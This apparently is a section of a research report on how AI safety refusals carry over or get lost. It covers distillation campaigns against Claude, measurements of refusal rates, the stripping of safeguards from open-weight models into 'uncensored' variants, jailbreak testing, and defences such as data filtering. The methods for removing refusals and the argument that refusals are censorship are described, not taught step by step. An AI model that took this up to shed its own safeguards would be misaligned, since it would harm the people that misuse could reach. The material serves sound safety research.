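A follower can also use the leader's papers and data to train its own assistant to refuse requests. In 2022 Anthropic released a large set of human ratings that compared assistants' answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. Meta said in its July 2023 paper on Llama 2 that it had used the harmlessness ratings to train the reward model that judged its assistant's safety. Such acknowledgments by followers are hard to find for safety frameworks. However, Anthropic influenced Meta by publishing the ratings before it had an assistant on the market, so the case supports openness about safety methods more than the race to the top.

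Public safety data has become common since then. One example is WildJailbreak, a 2024 collection that *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?* (2026) used in its experiments. It contains harmful and harmless requests, some stated plainly and others in the style of a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. A developer can use the harmless ones to check for over-refusal. Developers that train on the same collection will end up with assistants that refuse similar requests.

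Developers sometimes deliberately imitate another product's limits. When the French company Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, it suggested a short standing instruction telling the model to avoid harmful content. In its paper, Mistral described this as similar to what Meta had done with Llama 2. It also showed how the two models answered a question about how to "kill" (stop) a Linux process. Llama 2 declined, while Mistral's model explained how to do it. Mistral had copied the limit but left out some of the over-refusal, and anyone running the model could omit the instruction.

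Documented cases like Mistral's are rare. In 2023, many assistants apologised and lectured the way ChatGPT did, but similar instructions to raters could also explain that.

### The accusations of distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Developers routinely distil their own models into smaller, cheaper ones, and the ChatGPT imitators of 2023 were early, crude examples of distilling another developer's model. In 2026 the practice became the subject of a diplomatic dispute, partly over whether the student keeps the teacher's safety behaviour.

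In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In June it told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million more, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*. By September, when the company published *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), it was accusing seven developers. It gave these counts for five of them:

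| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alibaba | May to July | over 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | over 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | over 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | over 3.4 million |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | over 400,000 |

The other two were SenseTime, which allegedly bought transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude, and MiniMax, which allegedly set up a reselling service to collect such transcripts. OpenAI made its own accusation against Moonshot at the end of September, according to *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026).

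None of the three companies accused in February had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. Chen and Zhang (2026) report in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* that Alibaba had not answered their request for comment.

Moonshot responded in July, after its Kimi K3 model drew wide attention and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the company had drawn on Anthropic's Fable model to develop it. Huang Zhenxin, who runs Moonshot's enterprise business, denied that K3 was a distilled copy and credited its performance to original design work, as 李 (2026) reported in *Kimi K3火了，月之暗面回应争议*. Another employee joked that Moonshot must have set a world record, because only 15 days separated Fable's release from K3's, according to 华尔街见闻's *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*. Researchers quoted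 in Shen's (2026) *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* pointed to a lack of evidence for the accusation.

The 15-day gap is a fair objection to the claim about Fable, but not to Anthropic's September account, which concerns the older Opus models. China's commerce ministry called the American allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026). Not every Chinese developer distilled rivals' models. ByteDance reportedly barred its researchers from doing so in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result, according to *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful* (Stan, 2026).

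Anthropic's claim that distilled models lose safeguards grew stronger during the year. In February it wrote that illicitly distilled models were "unlikely to retain" safeguards, and in September that Claude's safeguards "do not transfer". It published no refusal rates for the accused companies' models either time, and it had an interest in the answer because it competes with these companies and supports export controls on chips for China.

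The claim is partly true, because a student model that trains on Claude's answers does not acquire Anthropic's classifiers, which are separate software. The student could learn Claude's trained refusals if they were in the data, but probably few were. The campaigns targeted coding, tool use and logical reasoning, and people who ask for help with code seldom get a refusal. The imitators of 2023 had trained on ordinary conversations, which included some requests that ChatGPT refused.

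When one model is trained on another's answers, abilities may generalize further beyond the training data than refusals do. Anthropic reports from its own research that a distilled model can help with dangerous biology or hacking even when its training data contains little about either. If so, a later developer could train a model on a million answers about programming and make it better at dangerous tasks but no more likely to refuse them. This is the best argument for the counterclaim, though Anthropic gave no figures to support it.

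A leader's refusals can also limit what a follower collects. According to Anthropic, Zhipu first tried to collect answers to hacking problems from Fable, which has stronger safeguards in that area, and eventually gave up. It then turned to the older Opus 4.6 and a model from another American company because its staff judged those models' safeguards to be weaker.

### Refusal rates before and after distillation

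Researchers usually test whether a distilled model has kept its teacher's abilities and not whether it has kept the teacher's safety behaviour, as *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) points out. A few recent experiments did measure safety, but they used small open-weight models, so they are only a rough guide to what happens when a large company distils Claude.

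Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, took three small assistants that already refused most harmful requests and distilled a larger model from the same family into each. The training data was a standard set of about 15,000 harmless instructions. The student minimised a loss with two equal parts:

L = 0.5 × L_answer + 0.5 × L_teacher

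L_answer is smaller when the student gives the reference answer a higher probability. L_teacher measures how far the student's probabilities for each next word are from the teacher's, and is zero when they match.

The researchers did this with and without the chat template, the hidden markers that show a model where the user's turn ends and its own begins. They then sent every student model harmful requests in the normal chat format. The figures are the percentages of requests that got a harmful answer on two public tests.

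| Student | Test | Before | After, no chat template | After, chat template |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | HarmBench | 12.2 | 29.8 | 39.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | SORRY-Bench | 26.7 | 27.4 | 30.9 |
| Gemma 2 2B | HarmBench | 11.6 | 14.3 | 19.6 |
| Gemma 2 2B | SORRY-Bench | 16.0 | 19.2 | 51.4 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | HarmBench | 17.7 | 17.8 | 30.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | SORRY-Bench | 36.3 | 34.9 | 41.0 |

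Every student became less safe when it trained in the chat format, and some became much less safe. The teachers had also been trained to refuse, but the instructions were harmless and rarely gave them reason to, so the students got almost no practice at refusing. Further training seems to reduce safety most when it uses the chat format, which is also how users talk to an assistant. That format also produced the most useful students, so developers have a reason to choose it.

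Budathoki and colleagues attribute the rise in harmful answers mainly to the student's chat template, but their own figures fit this poorly. Harmful answers on SORRY-Bench rose to 18.3% when only the student, Gemma, used the template, and reached 51.4% only when the teacher used it too.

A developer can also distil safety deliberately. *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026) describes student models that learned from a teacher with ordinary refusal training. Averaged over four tests, they gave harmful answers to 1.78% of attacks at first and 15.82% after later fine-tuning. The students that best retained their safety learned from a teacher whose safety training began in its first stage, and that teacher corrected the students' own answers. So refusals can transfer, but the usual kind weakens when somebody trains the student further, as most followers do.

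*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that students trained on a teacher's answers to resist jailbreaks in many languages became easier to misuse. Borrowed refusals can also weaken a model's reasoning. *ThinkSafe* (2026) reports a safety gain of 25.3% for a DeepSeek model trained on safe answers from Alibaba's Qwen3, but exchanging answers between model families made reasoning notably worse every time. *ThinkSafe* recommends that each model write its own refusals, which keeps its reasoning intact and makes a rival's answers unnecessary.

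Over-refusal can pass to the student as well. Under one prompt format in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, a Gemma 3 student declined 10% of harmless requests and its teacher declined 32%, so matching its teacher would have made the student more annoying to use. *SafeSteer* (2026) shows that this is avoidable. The researchers had pushed the teacher towards refusing, so it refused nearly all of 805 harmless instructions, yet its student learned the safety behaviour without over-refusing.

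Some distilled models inherit quirks from the model they were trained to imitate. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) examined two models that DeepSeek had distilled from its R1 model, one built on Llama and the other on Qwen. Both write out their reasoning before they answer. For some requests, the first sentence of the Llama-based model's reasoning determined whether it would refuse, and first sentences with nearly the same meaning reliably led to opposite results. The Qwen-based model showed the same patterns. A shared quirk like this could help outsiders recognize that two models were distilled from the same one.

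### Identical requests to different assistants

Outsiders rarely know what a commercial model was trained on, but they can send the same requests to several assistants, as Reuters did with Grok and its rivals. For text, the most useful comparisons come from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models.

In September 2025, CAISI published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones. When tested with a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.

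CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model that Z.ai, the company also known as Zhipu, released on 16 June 2026. It was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time. The results differed by subject:

- CAISI sent 30 requests for help with cyberattacks, each with a clearly malicious or unauthorised purpose. GLM-5.2 refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. The jailbreaks often made its answers less detailed.
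- CAISI then gave it 10 longer tasks that involved building working attacks on known software flaws, with no stated malicious purpose. GLM-5.2 never refused.
- On sensitive questions about biology, GLM-5.2 complied less often than the other Chinese models tested but much more often than the American ones, and gave more detail than the American ones did.

CAISI tested the American models as the public gets them, with the developers' filters on, but it downloaded the Chinese models and ran them on its own servers without added filters. Some of the gap in biology may therefore come from Anthropic's and OpenAI's classifiers rather than from better-trained refusals. This is still the right test for the weakest-follower measure, because anyone who downloads GLM-5.2 can run it without filters. The test even understates the risk, since that person can also remove the model's remaining refusals.

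Researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested that Z.ai distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment for *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat*. Anthropic's count of Zhipu's exchanges starts in June, the month GLM-5.2 came out, so much of that material probably came too late to be used in training it. If the researchers are right, GLM-5.2 is an awkward case for Anthropic, because it is a distilled model that refuses most openly malicious requests. But the test results can't show whether those refusals came from distillation or from Z.ai's own training.

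### A shared form, different topics

Nearly every large developer now ships an assistant that declines some requests, usually with a short apology and often with an offer of something safer. The topics that trigger a refusal vary much more. GLM-5.2, like American models, refuses when a user declares an intention to attack someone, but it discusses sensitive biology far more readily than they do.

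According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude write "censorship-safe" alternatives to questions about dissidents, party leaders and authoritarianism, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from these subjects. If this is accurate, DeepSeek took Claude's polite way of avoiding questions and applied it to questions that Claude would have answered.

The training recipes are just as adaptable. *ThinkSafe* has a model write refusals to harmful prompts, uses a second model to discard the bad ones, and fine-tunes the first model on the rest. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) applied the same recipe to political prompts. The procedure doesn't depend on the topic, so a developer can use it to stop a model from helping with nerve agents or from discussing an election.

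A follower's refusal rate therefore depends heavily on which requests the tester chooses. GLM-5.2 would look fairly close to the American models on CAISI's malicious cyber requests but much worse on CAISI's biology questions. A Chinese assistant would probably refuse questions about Chinese dissidents more often than any of the American models, but those refusals would hardly count as safety.

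## How open-weight models lose their refusals

Someone who downloads an open-weight model gets all of its refusals, because they are in the weights, whereas a developer who distils a rival's model may or may not pick up its refusals. Most people who download a model leave the refusals in place, so the original developer's default carries over. A few remove them and publish the altered copy as an uncensored variant, which anyone can then download.

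### Why the refusals come off and the ability stays

A model acquires most of its knowledge in the first stage of training, including whatever the training text contains about viruses or network security. Refusal training comes late and uses far less data. It teaches the model when to decline but hardly changes what the model has already learned.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes Jain and colleagues as writing that fine-tuning usually adds a minimal "wrapper" on top of a model's capabilities. A little further training can restore the capabilities that the wrapper hid. In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internal machinery could determine whether it refused a request, and that removing this part made models much more willing to answer, as Stokel-Walker recounts in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (2026).

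In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) at FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, tested knowledge and refusal separately. They first gave models multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and hacking that were related to weapons but harmless enough that models rarely refuse them. Then they sent openly dangerous requests. Removing the safeguards made no significant difference to the multiple-choice scores, so refusal training had evidently left the dangerous knowledge in place. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the models without safeguards complied with as many as 95%.

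Removing a model's refusals is also cheap. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) cites a team that stripped most of the protections from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200 with 2024 technology. Automated tools have since cut the work to as little as a few minutes, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. The head of one AI security company told NPR that a $400 laptop was enough.

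### What the variants will answer

Sokhansanj searched a large hosting site for language models whose names, tags or descriptions suggested somebody had weakened their safeguards, and by September 2025 had found 8,608 repositories, each of which usually contains one model. Testing them all would have taken too much computing, so Sokhansanj chose 20 from different model families and added five unmodified models for comparison. Each model received 50 unsafe prompts about subjects such as drug synthesis, phishing and disinformation. Sokhansanj used GPT-5 to classify whether each answer complied, and its classifications matched Sokhansanj's on 99.7% of a sample of 300.

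The unmodified models complied with 19.2% of the requests on average, and the modified ones with 80.0%. On plainly harmful instructions, such as to write a phishing script, the rate rose from about zero to more than 75%. Model size made no consistent difference, and some variants with 14 billion parameters complied as often as others with 70 billion.

Most of the 20 variants are not altered copies of the five comparison models, so this was not a strict before-and-after test. One of those five, a Qwen model that DeepSeek had distilled from R1, complied with 39% of the requests before anyone uncensored it. The search terms also included "roleplay", so the 8,608 repositories probably include some models that still refuse such requests. Neither problem comes close to explaining a difference of 61 percentage points.

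*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tested whether any open-weight model could withstand a determined attempt to remove its refusals. The team, led by the University of Waterloo and FAR.AI, tried nine kinds of attack on 21 models and searched for the most effective version of each. They counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning. Without that rule, an attacker could score well by producing a model that agrees to everything but knows very little. When the team dropped the rule, one Qwen model's score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%.

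One study of 21 models scored their answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were. For each model, at least one attack produced a score above 0.74. Ordinary models with 7 or 8 billion parameters reached 0.86 to 0.90. Even fine-tuning on harmless data raised the scores, so a business that adapts an open-weight model for its own customers may weaken its refusals without meaning to.

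The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes the 21 models as some of the most popular open-weight models. This overstates their popularity somewhat, since none had more than about 8 billion parameters, several were base models that had not been trained as assistants, and five were versions of a single Llama model that researchers had hardened. However, Hossain and colleagues also attacked two larger models, with 32 and 70 billion parameters, and got scores of at least 0.86 from both.

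### More knowledge, more to lose

Dombrowski and colleagues found that stripping a large model releases more dangerous ability than stripping a small one. They estimated a model's effective dangerous capability as

E = *a* × *c*

where *a* is the share of the multiple-choice questions it answers correctly and *c* is the share of dangerous requests it complies with. The safety gap is E after someone removes the safeguards minus E before. Since removal hardly affects *a*, the gap is roughly *a* multiplied by the rise in *c*.

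On the biology questions, *a* rose from about 55% for the smallest Llama 3 model to about 85% for the largest. The table shows the formula's results, assuming each model complies with 5% of dangerous requests before its refusals are removed and 95% after. The real compliance rates varied by model.

| Llama 3 model | Correct answers (*a*) | E before | E after | Safety gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
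| 1 billion parameters | 55% | 0.03 | 0.52 | 0.50 |
| 405 billion parameters | 85% | 0.04 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

A developer that tests only the protected model will miss this. Before their refusals were removed, most of the Llama models had an E below 0.05 regardless of size, because they complied with so few requests.

The formula is crude because it doesn't correct for guessing. Guessing alone gets 25% on questions with four options, so even a model that knew nothing would seem to have some dangerous ability. Correcting for this makes the trend steeper, since knowledge beyond guessing rises from 40% in the smallest model to 80% in the largest. A more serious weakness is that a good score on multiple-choice questions doesn't mean a model could guide somebody through making a weapon. Dombrowski and colleagues also tested only two model families, Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5, and say they would need to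 test more before generalising.

### From one upload to thousands of copies

In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the security company 10a Labs traced how uncensored variants spread between January 2024 and early March 2026. It counted 3,471 original variants and 8,164 repackaged copies, an average of 2.4 copies per original. It also counted 1,643 applications that use, recommend or default to an uncensored model.

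First, a producer removes the refusals from an open-weight model and uploads the result. At least 1,055 accounts have done this, and 61% of them published only one variant. Next, a repackager compresses the variant by storing its numbers less precisely, so that it fits on an ordinary computer. Only 24% of producers also repackage, and three accounts made 52% of all the compressed copies. Some repackagers take requests from users. Finally, a programmer connects one of the copies to a chatbot or other application.

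If the hosting site deletes a producer's upload, copies remain available from other accounts, in other file formats and on other sites, and applications that use them keep working. One producer's 192 variants had led to about 1,800 copies by other people. The unmodified model also remains available, so someone else can remove its refusals again. The big repackagers are a smaller group to target. One of the top three has since disappeared from the site along with its 936 copies, though 10a Labs says that further copies persist elsewhere.

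Producers published about 89 new variants a month before an automated tool for removing refusals came out in November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards. New applications had started to increase several months earlier, from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 by late 2025. 10a Labs attributes this growth to easier installation. Application developers already had plenty of variants to choose from, and most stuck to a few familiar ones. One family of variants powered 30% of the applications.

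10a Labs classed 411 of the applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious, meaning their makers designed them for hacking, fraud, writing malware or otherwise exploiting the lack of safeguards. It classed the other 75% as ambiguous, because they could serve lawful or harmful purposes. The largest category overall was general-purpose chatbots, at 37%. These proportions are rough, because an AI model sorted the applications in a single pass and nobody checked a sample by hand. The count also covers only applications with public code, and criminals have good reason to keep theirs private.

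### How much people use them

The variants probably account for a very small share of AI use. Sokhansanj tracked 43.1 million downloads across all 8,608 variant repositories, with figures missing for about a tenth of them. One ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had 38.4 million. The variants made up less than half a percent of the more than 2 million models on the hosting site at the time. Hardly anyone offered them as an online service either. A large company that resells access to AI models listed 529 models in October 2025, and one was uncensored.

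Downloads are a poor measure of use, however, because one person may download the same model repeatedly onto rented computers, or download it once and use it offline for years. The public applications are mostly obscure, with about 11,600 "stars" (the code site's equivalent of bookmarks) between them, or roughly seven each.

The number of variants has grown quickly. NPR counted more than 6,000 of one common type in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. Use has not necessarily grown as fast. Compressed versions made up 47.5% of the repositories in Sokhansanj's collection but only 10.1% of the downloads, judging by the file labels. Many of the copies 10a Labs counted may therefore matter more as backups than as models people run.

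Variants would barely change the use-weighted measure. If they had 1% of all use (an invented figure, probably too high) and refused 20% of harmful requests, while everything else refused 90%, the average refusal rate would be 89.3% instead of 90%. The weakest-follower measure would be close to zero, because the most compliant variant in Sokhansanj's test answered nearly every request. But that result covers only tasks that open-weight models can do. These models are less than a year behind the best closed ones, according to NPR's account of the International AI Safety Report, a review led by Yoshua Bengio.

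Evidence of how people use these variants is mostly anecdotal, because the models run on users' own machines, where developers can't see the conversations. NPR reports that someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building. On a cybercrime forum, a user recommended a refusal-removal tool to someone who wanted AI help with scam calls. These cases show that some people who want to misuse AI look for the least protected model, but not how many do.

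### The case for uncensored models

People have lawful reasons to want a model that doesn't refuse. Security researchers need to discuss attacks to prevent them, and police may want to simulate a terrorist plot. Over-refusal also annoys people whose work involves sensitive subjects.

The people who make variants and removal tools also object to refusals on principle. The developer of one popular tool calls refusals censorship and complained to NPR that a "very small set of entities" decides what is acceptable. The developer sees an AI model as an information tool, like a search engine, and thinks some criminals will inevitably use it, as they use other tools. The developer also argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will stay in power forever.

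Sokhansanj's test inadvertently supports part of this objection. The 50 "unsafe" prompts included requests for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty and for a post questioning the Chinese Communist Party's role in the Cultural Revolution, because Chinese rules restrict such material. Few people outside China would call a model less safe for starting to answer these. In February 2025 the AI search company Perplexity released a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions the Chinese government censors, which was arguably an improvement.

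The objection is much weaker for phishing scripts or drug recipes. Many variants have lost their refusals on every topic, so a user who wants frank answers about Tibet gets a model that will also help make a bomb. Samuel Hunter, who studies terrorism at the University of Nebraska at Omaha, told NPR that some variants respond to such plans with cheerful encouragement. He worries about the effect on an isolated person. Even Arditi, whose research helped make refusals easy to remove, told Stokel-Walker, "I honestly feel a bit torn."

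A vendor's refusals are milder than state censorship as long as users can switch to an assistant with different rules. If safety defaults carried over perfectly, users would lose that option, because every mainstream assistant would follow the first deployer's judgement and decline the same requests. Spreading a safety default successfully therefore strengthens the case for uncensored models, at least on subjects where reasonable people disagree about what is harmful. Sokhansanj suggests letting communities or individual users adjust a model to their own values, so that fewer people feel they need a fully uncensored one.

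### Training a model to resist tampering

Some researchers have tried to make refusals harder to remove. In one approach, the developer repeatedly simulates an attack during training and adjusts the model so that it still refuses afterwards. Hossain and colleagues tested a Llama model that other researchers had hardened this way. Its worst score for harmful answers was 0.12 lower than the ordinary version's, but its accuracy on the general test was about 18%, compared with 45% for the ordinary version. Some of the drop in accuracy came from answers in the wrong format, but most of it came from wrong answers.

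They also applied seven published defences to each of three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Some did better against a much weaker attack that used little harmful data. After tuning, one defence reduced the score on a Qwen model from 0.56 to 0.07. So such defences might help against careless or half-hearted tampering, even if they don't stop a determined person.

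*Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) reports tests of two defenses meant to resist tampering. Under well-known attacks that involve no retraining, success rates rose from mostly below 10% to between 16% and 96%. Kuo, Smith and Yadav concluded that a model remains vulnerable as long as it has the harmful knowledge, however well it has learned to refuse.

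Researchers tend to overrate the defences they develop. According to a review that Hossain and colleagues cite, papers in this field often report that a defence resists thousands or tens of thousands of steps of hostile training, where each step is one small update to the weights. When other researchers test the same defences, the best withstand several hundred steps.

### Leaving the knowledge out

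Because refusal training can leave dangerous knowledge in a model, a developer can instead try to keep the model from learning it. O'Brien and colleagues tried this for biology that could help someone make a weapon. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on ordinary data and some on filtered data. The filter first checked each document for terms from a list. The stricter version removed every document with at least two of these terms, which was 8% to 9% of the data. In the milder version, a classifier checked some of the flagged documents and kept those it judged harmless. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training.

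The filtered models did much worse on questions about dangerous biology but no worse on unrelated subjects. They withstood up to 10,000 steps of adversarial fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about that biology, more than ten times as much as models with the best defences added after training.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information from a prompt or a web search. Adding training to resist this helped somewhat, but none of the defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and gave it the missing information.

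Ten thousand training steps can also be inexpensive. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes a similar experiment on protein models and estimates the computing cost of one hostile retraining run at about $50. An attacker would still have to find the right material and know how to train a model with it. Filtering therefore protects best against people without expertise, whom an AI assistant could help most, and does little against a laboratory with its own biologists.

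Newer methods look more durable still, though researchers have tried them only on small models:

- *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes removing individual words and word fragments instead of whole documents. The test subject was medicine, as a harmless substitute for weapons. With 1.8 billion parameters, a model filtered in this way needed 13 times as much retraining to recover its medical knowledge as one that had gone through unlearning, which means training a finished model to lose specific knowledge.
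- Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, filtered out medical text and also actively suppressed medical knowledge throughout the main training. Recovering the knowledge took over 20 times as much retraining as after filtering alone, in a model with 1 billion parameters.
- *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes confining unwanted knowledge to one part of a model and then deleting that part. Recovery was slow even when the researchers retrained the model specifically to bring the knowledge back.

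The size of filtering's advantage depends heavily on the test. In the first of these experiments, filtering out whole documents was only 1.5 times as durable as unlearning, whereas O'Brien and colleagues found a more than tenfold advantage over a different set of defences. Filtering also suits some dangers better than others. A developer can remove most virology from the training data and still have a good general assistant, but a model that can write and debug software already has much of what it needs to attack software.

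Filtering the training data is attractive for carry-over because developers who build on the model inherit the effects automatically. As with Stable Diffusion 2.0, they can't simply switch the filtering off, and removing a model's refusals doesn't also undo it.

### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language model since GPT-2. OpenAI had trained it to refuse harmful requests and filtered hazardous biology out of its training data, but assumed that somebody would remove the refusals anyway. So before the release, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) attacked the model themselves, as they report in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They considered an attacker with technical skill and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build a similar model from scratch.

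Wallace and colleagues used further training to bring an open-weight model's refusal rate on unsafe requests close to 0% without reducing its general abilities. They then trained it to be as good as possible at dangerous biology, with access to a web browser, and separately at hacking.

The biology training improved gpt-oss considerably. It was generally slightly better than the open-weight models used for comparison, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3. It did worse than OpenAI's closed model o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, but about as well as o3 on average on tests by SecureBio, an outside non-profit. The hacking training helped very little. Neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

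OpenAI's threshold for serious concern is "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known threats. According to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's safety advisory group concluded that even the maliciously trained model did not reach that threshold. This finding contributed to the decision to release the weights.

OpenAI was judging its own product, but some of its choices made gpt-oss look more dangerous. Wallace and colleagues gave malicious training to gpt-oss but not to the rival open-weight models, so they probably overestimated how far ahead gpt-oss was in harmful capabilities. However, they had limited training data and did not try restoring the documents that OpenAI had filtered out, so a real attacker might get more out of the model than they did.

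The results for gpt-oss are less encouraging about data filtering. Besides removing the most hazardous material, OpenAI had roughly halved the data from several biology collections. The halving had no substantial effect, as gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. This doesn't contradict O'Brien and colleagues, who removed nearly everything on their chosen topics, because a model can apparently still learn most of a subject from half of its literature.

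Wallace and colleagues hoped that other developers would use their method. A month earlier, Dombrowski and colleagues had found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek tested their open-weight models with the safeguards removed.

Developers can use a worst-case test to judge whether a model is tolerable without protection, but the test doesn't protect the model, and the result changes as models improve. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open-weight models might eventually reach the High threshold. In September 2026 Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, a newer open-weight model. It exploited known browser flaws in 12% of attempts and, in a separate test with its restrictions removed, complied with every harmful request. Wallace and colleagues also warned against comparing each release only with the models already available, because a series of open-weight releases could together reach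 a dangerous level of risk even if each added only a little.

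## Usage policies and licences

A model's refusal depends on the information available to it, which is usually one conversation. A usage policy binds the person or company using the model, so it can forbid uses that look harmless in any single request. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, barred its customers from automatically posting generated text anywhere that more than 100 people might see it. A model can't determine how many people will read a restaurant review it writes, or whether a request to reconstruct somebody's movements from a list of dates and places comes from a biographer or a stalker.

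A policy also gives the developer grounds to act after a breach, by warning customers, limiting their use or closing their accounts. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) compared the policies of 30 developers as of April 2024 and found that 22 forbade customers to train other models on the outputs or to build a competing service. The American complaints about distillation rest partly on such rules. Each request in a distillation campaign may be an ordinary coding question, so only a rule about its purpose can prohibit it.

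### From OpenAI's first rules to thirty policies

From 2020, OpenAI reviewed each application that outside developers built on GPT-3 before the public could use it. OpenAI could enforce its rules by cutting off access. In 2021 it cut off Project December, a chatbot service that some people used to simulate dead relatives, after the service's creator refused to add monitoring and other limits.

In June 2022, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs jointly recommended that developers publish usage rules against harms such as spam and fraud. The three companies' rules are therefore similar partly because of this agreement, and later developers could have followed the joint statement without looking at OpenAI's own policy.

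By April 2024 the policies in Klyman's sample contained 127 distinct restrictions. All 30 developers prohibited illegal content. Of these, 26 also explicitly banned misinformation or disinformation, 26 banned harassment, and 21 mentioned harm to children. Nine restricted political content, seven mentioned weapons, and seven mentioned surveillance. Klyman suggests that some developers worry more about politics and reputation than about harm or legal liability, since more named misinformation than child abuse. The general ban on illegal content weakens this inference, because it covers child abuse but not most misinformation.

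The nine developers that restricted political content were all start-ups, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Amazon, Google and Meta had no such rule. The other start-ups may have copied the rule from OpenAI, but Google and Meta also sell political advertising, which gave them a reason to leave it out.

Klyman measured the similarity of two policies by the share of the 127 categories that both banned or both left out. This makes short policies look similar even when they ban different uses. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi banned 6 uses and the American company Together banned 7. If the two lists had nothing in common, they would still match on the other 114 categories, or 90%.

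The figures are more informative for long policies. Anthropic banned 69 uses and Cohere 46, and they agreed on fewer than 60% of categories, so they shared at most 32 bans. Klyman counted two bans as the same only if the wording was nearly identical, which makes the policies look more different than they are in substance. But if the developers had copied each other's policies wholesale, the wording would have been nearly identical. The leading closed developers evidently wrote their own rules, though they may have taken ideas from one another.

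*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (Zeng et al., 2024) compares 16 policy documents from nine developers with eight government policies from the European Union, the United States and China. The researchers read every line manually and sorted the risks into 314 categories within 45 broader ones. Every company's rules covered harassment, privacy violations and other crimes. Only the two Chinese developers, DeepSeek and Baidu, banned disrupting the social order, and their wording resembled Chinese regulations. No company prohibited using AI to undermine workers' rights or worsen their jobs, although a 2023 White House order had listed that risk.

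Zeng and colleagues also compared OpenAI's 2023 policy with its January 2024 revision. In the revision, OpenAI dropped its bans on depicting violence and on "military and warfare" uses, made its rules on fraud less detailed, and added more detail on political manipulation. A company that copied the 2023 policy and never updated its copy would have had a stricter rule on military uses than OpenAI.

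### Bans that have spread since 2024

Some of the gaps have closed. In 2024 Zeng and colleagues found that only one developer, Stability AI, specifically prohibited non-consensual nudity. By the end of 2025, OpenAI and Google had explicit rules against intimate images made without consent, and xAI barred pornographic depictions of real people. Stability AI's example is unlikely to have caused these changes. Several large developers had made a joint pledge on such images at the White House in September 2024, and the United States made publishing them a crime in May 2025.

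OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI all barred help with biological and chemical weapons by then, but rules on politics had diverged. OpenAI still prohibited campaigning and lobbying, while Anthropic had narrowed its ban in September 2025 to deceptive or disruptive uses and voter targeting. Anthropic's limits on surveillance were stricter than most.

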